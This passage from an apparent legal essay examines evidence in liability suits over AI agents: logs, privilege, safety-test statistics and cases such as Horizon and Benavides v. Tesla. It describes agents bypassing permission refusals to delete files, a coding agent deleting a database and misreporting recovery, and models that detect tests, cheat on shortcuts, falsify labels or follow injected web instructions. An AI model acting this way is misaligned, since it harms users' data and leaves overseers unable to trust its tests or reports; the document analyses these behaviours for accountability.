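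AI can also produce the evidence itself. Developers often have a second model read test transcripts and mark failures, because people cannot read them all. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system's output, but does not clearly apply when a party offers that output without an expert. The committee, chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, proposes changes to the federal rules. In August 2025, it proposed a new Rule 707 that would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert.

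Some commenters thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that courts already face the problem, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the proposal so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system produced the evidence reliably, though other proof would be enough in exceptional circumstances. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee did not recommend adopting the rule and that its parent body sent the rule back for further study in June. The US Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) does not include it among the amendments opened for public comment in August.

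Rule 707 is not in force, but a developer whose tests depend on an AI grader should still call an expert who has compared the grader's marks with human judgments. Otherwise the plaintiff can argue that the test results depend on a model no one has checked.

### Repairs after the accident

A developer that learns of the lost archive will probably change the agent within days. Under Rule 407, an American plaintiff cannot use a later repair to prove a defect, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. The plaintiff can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes this. If the developer's engineer testifies that nothing could have stopped the agent, the jury may then hear about the patch that stopped it. Courts have generally refused to extend the rule to investigations after an accident, so new tests that reveal the cause may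 be admissible even if the patch is not. California's courts do not apply their state's version of the rule to claims of strict product liability.

The Directive does not exclude repairs from evidence. Article 7(3) and recital 35 only prevent a court from finding a defect because of an update alone, and recital 34 takes a similar approach to recalls. The family could therefore show a European judge that the agent stopped getting around refusals after a one-line change to its instructions, which would suggest that a safer design would have been easy to build.

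### Judges who may consider everything

Civil-law countries such as Germany and France have no general hearsay rule in civil cases. German judges apply free evaluation of evidence under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which means they consider the whole proceedings and decide what they find convincing. A safety report written for the lawsuit is not excluded but may carry little weight. The absence of a hearsay rule makes it easier for a developer to submit evidence, but the judge then has to work out how far its author has shaped it.

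Judges in both countries usually appoint the technical expert themselves. In Germany, the parties can agree on a person, object to one who appears biased and put questions to the expert in court. A report that one party commissions counts as part of that party's argument rather than as expert evidence, although the judge must deal with any serious conflict between that report and the court expert's opinion. The court's expert, rather than the developer's own scientists, will therefore probably decide most German cases, but that expert may depend on the developer for access to the model.

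### Tests under lawyers' direction

Some tests may never reach the court because they are privileged. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its representatives prepare for an expected lawsuit. A developer's lawyers could hire a consultant to recreate the accident in the archive case and keep the result confidential if the agent failed again. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the plaintiff can still ask the engineers what the agent did, or run similar tests.

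A lawyer's involvement does not make ordinary safety work privileged. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a law firm engaged a security company to investigate, and the bank withheld the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons. An AI developer that investigates every serious incident could face the same ruling.

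A developer also can't easily use the favourable part of privileged work and withhold the rest. Under Rule 502(a), if it deliberately discloses some of this material in a federal case, it must also disclose other material on the same subject that in fairness should be considered with it. It must also hand over the facts and data its testifying expert considered. But if the lawyers hire two teams and show the expert only the successful team's work, the failed tests may remain hidden, even if the other side questions the expert under oath. In Europe, recital 42 protects legal professional privilege during disclosure, though the scope of that privilege varies with national law.

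### The Post Office and its computers

The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system shows what can happen when courts trust the party that controls a computer. The Post Office began introducing Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall Horizon showed. Many said they had taken nothing and could not explain the figures.

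Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended ending this requirement, and Parliament did so. According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, the Post Office had wanted the change. Criminal courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. But a subpostmaster saw only the branch's own screens and printouts, while Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

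Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office brought many of these prosecutions itself and assured the courts that the system was robust. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Misra's lawyers did not see that advice until 2020.

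Civil courts made the same mistake without the presumption. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that Parliament repealed the equivalent civil rule in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. In 2007, the High Court still found that Horizon had been working properly and ordered Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who represented himself, to repay about £26,000 and cover the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000.

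The outcome changed in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), in which about 550 claimants could afford lawyers and an expert. They sought Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which described faults and how to handle them. The Post Office resisted, arguing among other things that the log was irrelevant and under Fujitsu's control. Once the claimants' expert had the log and Fujitsu's internal fault reports, he could match bugs to discrepancies in branch accounts. The judge found that the first version of Horizon was not "remotely robust" and that bugs in the system had caused shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

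The presumption has survived. The UK government asked for views on reform in January 2025 (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have ended the presumption and required courts to be reasonably satisfied that any disputed computer evidence was reliable. According to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The amendment's sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it.

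Procedural rules may not be enough to end the presumption about computers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee, which writes these rules, agreed that the rules could not determine the admissibility of expert evidence, which remained a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common-law rule, so ending it may require a statute or a court decision.

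Unlike the Post Office, an AI developer under the Directive faces presumptions against it. But it could still gain much of the Post Office's advantage if the judge accepted its logs and assurances without seeing its records of similar failures.

### How American courts have handled requests for access

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), Cen, Ismael and Zheng studied disputes over access to AI and other automated systems. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. The courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24.

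Two of the cases show that access can depend heavily on how the judge views the company's evidence. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused access, partly because published studies had already validated the program. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies before the court and had been involved in the seventh.

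The defence in *Pickett* could also point to a similar program, FST. An audit of its code had found that FST left out some of the genetic data, which could overstate the evidence of guilt. The program's description did not reveal this, and the auditors had the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. Cen and colleagues call the underlying problem a "Catch-22" because a party needs evidence of a flaw to get access, but needs access to find that evidence.

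The 21 refusals all concern the source code of one program, whose vendor was not on trial, so they do not show how often an injured person would be refused access to an AI agent. The study's other cases are examples of arguments and do not show how often those arguments succeed. The Catch-22 should also be easier to escape under the Directive, because an injured person needs only a plausible case to request evidence, and a developer that withholds it risks a presumption of defect.

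Formal access may still be of little use. Cen and colleagues list seven advantages that developers have over their opponents: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the company gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The Times said it had spent more than 150 hours searching. Search results on one of the machines were erased, and the sides disagreed about who was to blame. Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. For instance, a developer that will not release its model's weights could offer supervised testing with enough computing power.

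### What makes a check real

In the archive case, the family's expert would need to test the agent that deleted the folder, not the one on sale by the time of the trial. This requires the same model weights, instructions, tools, permissions, safety filters and randomness settings. The developer should save these as soon as it learns of the claim. If it has already retired the model, a test that the successor passes is weak evidence that the original wasn't defective, since the change may have removed the fault.

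The expert also needs every relevant run, including failed, interrupted and repeated ones. If the developer ran 1,000 tests, changed the agent's instructions after 12 failures and then ran 1,000 more without a failure, the second set alone would be misleading evidence about the product the developer had sold. Automatically logging each run when it starts would make missing results easier to notice.

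Finally, the family should be able to choose an expert to design new tests. A confidentiality order can protect the model, and the court may have to make the developer pay for the computing time. Article 9 does not expressly give a claimant the right to run the product, so a developer may argue that it owes only existing records. The developer would then be asking the judge to rely on tests designed by its own staff, who had not expected the agent to work around a refused permission.

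## Logs of the incident

An incident log records the inputs, outputs, actions and settings from the session in which the harm occurred. Experts on both sides will usually ask for it first, because tests and safety reports show only how a system tends to behave, not what it did during the incident. In the archive case, the log could establish whether the customer told the agent to force the deletion or the agent bypassed the refusal on its own.

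### What a usable log holds

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model combines the developer's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may use, such as a program that runs commands, into one long text. The model responds with more text, which may include a tool call (a request to run one of those tools). The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Tidying a disk might take hundreds of rounds. A complete log would contain the exact text the model received and produced in every round, plus the settings in effect at the time.

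Developers mostly keep logs to fix bugs and bill customers, so their logs often lack details that a court would need.

| Part of the log | Common gap | What the developer then cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A product name instead of the exact set of weights | That its tests used the model that caused the harm |
| Hidden instructions | Today's template instead of the text sent that day | That it had told the agent to ask before deleting |
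| Conversation | Early messages that the software cut or summarised to save space | That the user had asked for the action |
| Tool calls and replies | The command without the reply | What the agent knew when it took the next step |
| Sampling settings, which control the randomness in the choice of words | The seed, a number that starts the random choices | That it has recreated the original conditions |
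| Safety-filter decisions | Actions that the filter let through | That the filter was running and checked this action |
| Permissions | The rights the agent held at that moment | That the customer had granted administrator rights |
| Timestamps | A common clock for all the machines involved | The order of events |

The operating system's missing reply could matter most in the archive case. If it was "access denied", the agent overrode a prohibition. If it was "file in use", the developer can argue that the agent was dealing with an ordinary technical obstacle. A log of only the agent's commands would look the same in both situations.

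An AI agent's own account of an incident is no substitute for logs, because it is another output of the system whose reliability is in dispute. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database and told him that he could not restore it, but he then did.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a fairly sparse log might comply even if it left out the system's hidden instructions.

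Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Under Article 16 of the Directive, however, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company that keeps its logs only for the minimum period could therefore lawfully delete the key evidence well before the deadline for a claim.

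The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products such as machinery, to August 2028. Even then, they will not apply to many consumer products. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online overview of the law, lists high-risk uses including critical infrastructure, education and employment, but nothing resembling a private user's disk-tidying agent. In the archive case, a missing log would therefore probably not raise a presumption by itself.

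Where the law requires logging, recital 46 extends the presumption of defect to products that lack the function. It is less clear whether the presumption applies if the product had the function but the company deleted the log. Article 10(2)(b) covers products that do not comply with safety requirements, whereas Article 19 requires the company to keep the log. A developer would therefore argue that a breach of Article 19 raises no presumption, and no court has decided the point.

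A developer that keeps no logs to protect itself could easily weaken its defence. It would have little evidence with which to contest the family's account, and the missing logs would help the family argue under Article 10(4) that proving the defect was excessively difficult.

### Retention and privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and an agent's log may include screenshots. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it and gives people a right to have their data erased. Article 17(3)(e) makes an exception for data needed for legal claims. A developer can easily rely on this exception to keep the log of one session after a complaint, but would find it much harder to justify keeping the logs of millions of people in case one of them sues.

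The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows how keeping logs as evidence can conflict with privacy. The Times and other publishers argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that might prove ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete. OpenAI, which normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed that OpenAI could stop preserving new chats from 26 September but had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January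 2026.

An injury claim usually needs only the log of the session in question and records of similar failures. A developer could keep the logs of all sessions briefly, and keep a log for longer after a complaint or a warning sign, such as the deletion of thousands of files. This would protect most users' privacy, but the developer would decide what counts as a warning sign. The developer might also lose the logs of uneventful sessions, which it would need to show how often the agent stopped when it was denied permission.

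### Penalties for lost data

In the United States, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if the party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost data were unfavourable to the party, or decide the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data.

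The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016) that the rules "do not demand perfection", but the penalties for intentional loss can end a case. *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020), a case note by the law firm Orrick, describes a trade-secrets dispute in which the startup AllRide left automatic deletion running on its email server and lost company-wide emails from before mid-March 2019. AllRide also wiped former employees' computers and switched to disappearing messages. The judge struck out its defence and entered default judgment against it.

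Under section 444 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys a document to keep it from its opponent, the court may treat the opponent's claims about the document's contents as proven. German courts have extended this rule so that they can ease or reverse the burden of proof even when the party was only negligent. An AI developer that lets a routine deletion run after receiving a complaint could therefore face worse consequences in Germany than under Rule 37(e) in the United States.

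### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV with Dillon Angulo, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

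*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains that after a crash, the car's Autopilot computer is supposed to compress its records into a file called a snapshot and send it to Tesla, whose servers unpack and index it. Tesla can then make an "augmented video" of what the system detected and did. The plaintiffs (Benavides's estate and Angulo) began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found the front camera's video and some diagnostic logs. It searched for the snapshot under the two identifiers it normally uses, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it.

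The car's computer, which the police had removed, held a second copy. According to *Paint It Black*, a magazine account of the case (Kushner, 2026), a police investigator took the computer to a Tesla service centre in June 2019. A technician with no training in data recovery connected it to another car and told the investigator that the file was corrupted. A forensic engineer later told Kushner that switching the computer on had started to overwrite its data.

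The plaintiffs obtained the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. That October, a hacker known as Green copied its data in front of both sides. A former Secret Service cybersecurity expert verified each step and made an identical copy for each party. Green read the chips directly instead of using Tesla's software. He recovered the whole snapshot and entries showing that the car had sent it and Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data since before the lawsuit.

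According to Kushner, the augmented video showed that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the end of the road and the SUV in its path, but had not braked or given a forward-collision warning. But vehicle records also supported Tesla, which argued that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and that the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for ignoring its alerts. Without such records, a developer has little more than the driver's word to rebut a claim.

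In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to find the snapshot, but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She refused to enter judgment against the company or treat the defect as proven, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. She applied Rule 37(b), which covers disobeyed discovery orders. Rule 37(e) would hardly have applied, because the plaintiffs had recovered the data. If the police had not kept the computer, Tesla's mistaken statement that the snapshot had never arrived might have gone uncorrected.

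It is still unclear why Tesla's searches did not find the snapshot. The manager of the Autopilot team thought somebody had probably deleted it along with a large batch of other files. Suspicion alone is unreliable evidence of deletion. Kushner's article originally included an allegation by lawyers that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data in a Texas case, until the same lawyers found that it had not.

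On 1 August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%, and awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argued that the jury should never have heard about the missing data, because a company's conduct after a crash cannot show that the car was defective. According to the motion, the judge had ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but had let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla is right that losing a file cannot change how a car was designed, but the loss does affect how far a jury should trust the company's other evidence. Under the Directive, a failure to disclose can itself raise a presumption of defect.

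Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports her view that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending when it was last updated in July. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla and challenges the finding of liability and the punitive damages, but it does not list the data evidence among the issues.

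In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, advises letting nobody touch the computer after a serious Tesla crash and securing a forensic record of who handles it. A chatbot runs on the developer's servers, so there is no such computer to secure after an incident. The user may have screenshots, but only the developer has the hidden instructions and the filter decisions. The court therefore needs another way to tell whether anyone has altered the log.

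### Making a log hard to alter

A cryptographic digest is a short string calculated from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same digest, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. In a chained log, each entry's digest is calculated from its text and the previous digest, so altering one entry changes every later digest. The developer then gives the latest digest to an outside party, such as a time-stamping service.

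In a simplified version that is easy to check by hand, a computer turns each entry into a number. It then multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the entry's number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new digest. For the first entry, the previous digest is 0.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent tries to delete the photo folder | 412 | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
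| 2. Operating system refuses permission | 285 | 31 × 412 + 285 = 13,057 | 96 |
| 3. Agent deletes the folder with the maintenance program | 760 | 31 × 96 + 760 = 3,736 | 745 |

The developer gives the final digest, 745, to an outsider when the session ends. A week later, an employee replaces the second entry with "User confirms the deletion", which has the number 530. The second digest becomes 341 and the third becomes 364. The third no longer matches the outsider's 745, so the family's expert can see that somebody changed the log. Removing the second entry would give a final digest of 571, which doesn't match either.

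Because this example has only 997 possible digests, a forger could keep rewording the last entry until its digest was 745. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible digests, and there is no publicly known practical way to find a second text with the same digest as a given text.

An outsider must hold a copy of the final digest, because a developer with the only copy could alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain. The developer should also lodge digests often, since it can still rewrite anything recorded after the last one. If the outsider is a supervised ("qualified") provider of time stamps, Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation requires courts to presume that its time stamp shows the right time and that the data it covers are intact. The outsider receives only the digest, so the users' conversations stay private.

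A chain cannot show an event that the software never recorded. If the log has no field for safety-filter decisions, an intact chain cannot show whether the filter was on. A chain also preserves any false entries the software makes. For example, a program that wrongly records "user confirmed" whenever a dialogue box closes will produce a consistent log of confirmations that never took place.

If every session has its own chain, a developer can also discard an embarrassing session and present the others as intact. Numbering all sessions in one sequence, and lodging digests that cover the sequence, would reveal that a session was missing. The log should also be kept out of the agent's reach. In the archive case, the agent had gained administrator rights on the customer's computer, so it could have altered or deleted a log stored there.

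### What happened and why

A complete log whose digests are held by an outside party is strong evidence of what the system did, but much weaker evidence of why. In CLM, a publication for the insurance claims industry, Frank Ramos, a lawyer who defends manufacturers, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The engineers can reconstruct the sequence of decisions from the logs but cannot say why the network made the car accelerate. He advises companies to log every decision with its inputs and the system's level of confidence. A language model's confidence level is easy to misread, because a high probability for the next word of a command is not an assessment that the command is safe.

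Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may preserve it. In the archive case, the family would quote the agent's reasoning to the judge if it included "permission denied, so I need a tool with higher privileges", and the developer would quote it if it included "the user has approved this". Experiments have found that models' written reasoning sometimes omits factors that changed their answers, so neither passage would reliably establish why the agent acted as it did.

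If the log in the archive case is complete and shows the agent working around the refusal, the developer can no longer blame an intruder or another program, and the family has most of what it needs to prove an obvious malfunction. A developer that sets up trustworthy logging may therefore end up proving the other side's case.

The customer's computer may hold a separate record, since operating systems log refused permissions and programs run as administrator. The developer cannot edit these logs, but continued use of the computer may overwrite them. The developer's expert will ask whether the recovery firm worked on a copy of the disk, because otherwise the firm may have altered the original.

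Even with both records, the court would have evidence from only one session. It could not tell from that session whether the agent gets around almost every refusal or one in a million, so the developer would need other evidence to argue that the failure was rare.

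## Results of safety tests

Repeated tests can estimate how often an agent works around a refused permission. Developers run thousands of tests before they release a model, and they will probably offer the results in most cases about emergent behaviour. A clean result is good evidence that a system does not often fail under the test conditions, but poor evidence about emergent behaviour, because that behaviour is usually rare, dependent on an unusual situation, or both.

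### How developers test an agent

For the archive case, engineers could set up a virtual computer with a full disk, a folder of photographs and an operating system that blocks deletion of that folder. They would tell the agent to tidy the disk, let it work until it stopped or reached a time limit, and then check whether the folder was still there. A model's output is partly random, so they would repeat each task many times. The evaluation log should record every run in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it.

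| Item in the log | In the archive case | What the family's expert should check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tidy a full disk when the system refuses one deletion | Whether the virtual computer had a program that could get around the refusal |
| Prompt | The developer's hidden instructions and the user's request | Whether they match the text the model received on the day |
| Scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools | The product's own software or a simpler test version | Whether the agent had the same tools and rights as in the product |
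| Attempts | 50 runs of each of 40 tasks | Whether the developer made other runs |
| Scorer | A program that looks for the folder, or a second model that reads the transcript | How often the scorer misses a deletion |
| Exclusions | Runs that crashed or timed out | Whether a deletion caused the crash |

Excluding runs from test results can unintentionally hide the worst failures. For example, an agent that deletes system files might crash the virtual computer, and the testing software might then record a technical fault and drop the run.

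A test's timing also affects its relevance and credibility. Before release, engineers do not know which result would help in a later lawsuit, and an American court is more likely to accept their test log as a business record. However, they do not yet know which accident to test for. After a claim, they can copy the user's wording, the folder structure and the maintenance program from the incident log, which makes the test far more relevant. But by then they also know which result their employer needs, and they can adjust the set-up until they get it.

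The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's report on a model it released in September. It describes a test that OpenAI built after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models went beyond the scope of difficult cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and added a decoy, a vulnerable service outside the permitted target from which a model could steal the answer. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

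### What 2,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the developer in the archive case has a log of 2,000 runs that its engineers made before release to check how the agent handled errors. In every run the operating system refused a deletion, and the agent never deleted the folder. If the agent fails in a fraction p of such sessions and the runs are independent, the chance of 2,000 runs without a failure is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, which here is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

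If the system refuses a deletion in 4 million customer sessions a month, a failure rate of 0.15% would mean 6,000 lost folders a month. The test provides no evidence of losses on that scale, but it cannot rule them out.

The same calculation shows how much the result should change a court's opinion. Suppose the judge is 70% sure that the agent has a defect but, because the incident log is missing, does not know whether the agent or another program deleted the folder. The table compares an agent that fails at a given rate with one that never fails, and assumes that the developer has hidden nothing.

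| Failure rate of a defective agent | Chance of 2,000 clean runs | Belief in the defect after the test | Deletions in 4 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in a billion | Almost 0% | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.135 | 24% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.82 | 66% | 400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.98 | Just under 70% | 40 |

The test would be strong evidence against a defect that occurs once in a hundred sessions, but almost no evidence against one that occurs once in 100,000. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure for this behaviour alone, and the developer has thousands of other behaviours to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions behaviours too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. Anthropic regards this as "an inherent limitation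 of behavioral evaluations".

If the incident log still exists and shows the agent getting around the refusal, nobody can argue that the agent never fails. Safety tests are then relevant only to how often it fails, which affects whether the public is entitled to expect fewer failures.

Even these figures are too favourable if the runs resemble one another. Suppose the 2,000 runs consist of 40 tasks with 50 repeats each. If the agent fails only when it finds a maintenance program, and none of the 40 virtual computers has one, more repeats will never reveal the fault. Statisticians estimate the number of independent runs as

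n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of runs, m is the number of repeats per task, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.1, the 2,000 runs are worth about 339, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to almost 0.9%. With ρ at 1, they are worth 40, and the bound is about 7%. A log without a single failure gives no way to estimate ρ, so the developer would have to justify its value from other tests.

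Failures in safety tests can cluster in a few scenarios. In one of Anthropic's tests, web pages contained hidden malicious instructions, and Fable 5.1 without its additional safeguards followed them in 29 of 1,100 attempts. All 29 failures occurred in 10 of the 110 scenarios, whereas failures spread at random would have occurred in about 26.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. A language model can learn during training to detect tests without anyone programming it to. Needham and colleagues (2025), who called this ability evaluation awareness, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

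Later work suggests that the ability to detect tests is common and grows with a model's size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it covers have internal signals that separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger open models detect tests better than smaller ones.

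Outside testers have already discounted good results because the model may have known it was being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning referred to being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out awareness of being tested as a partial explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates.

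A model's recognition that it is being tested matters in court only if it changes what the model does, and developers report far less about such changes. cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal computations linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company hardly estimates whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

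Experiments can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by changing that awareness while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted shortcut and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

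Researchers can also alter a model's internal signals. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), an experiment blurred the internal distinction between tests and real use in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points over 200 prompts, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness of being tested in two models did not raise their self-preservation scores. Increasing it in one of them, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Awareness could therefore hide the behaviour in that model, but it apparently did not do so in ordinary test runs.

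A court should therefore take evaluation awareness into account without rejecting every test because of it. Suppose the agent always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the 2,000 runs, the other 1,000 still count, and the upper bound doubles to 0.3%. If it recognises 99% of them, only 20 runs count, and the bound is about 14%. The family's expert could run the tasks with and without a line stating that the run is a test. A large difference in behaviour would discredit the developer's results. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

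### Tests unlike real use

Small differences between a test and real use can greatly change the result. For example, OpenAI found that Astra never tried to get around a second model's decision to block a command as unsafe. In simulated workplace applications, it circumvented restrictions in 0.0% of runs. But when the barrier came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%.

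In the test with "access denied" errors, which is the closest to the archive case, a leading model looked for a way around the errors in 19% of runs. That figure is not an estimate of how often customers lose files, because the test mostly covers low-stakes situations and leaves out the product's safeguards. But the family can still ask why the developer's own test found nothing in 2,000 runs.

Test results also depend on how the instructions are worded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A customer who types "tidy my disk" does not mention administrator tools, so safe behavior in tests that explicitly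 banned such tools would be weak evidence about that customer's risk.

American courts have sometimes tolerated such gaps. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. The court relied partly on earlier validation studies and required a written warning about the scores' limits. Cen and colleagues argue that such studies are often a poor substitute for testing a system under the conditions of the case.

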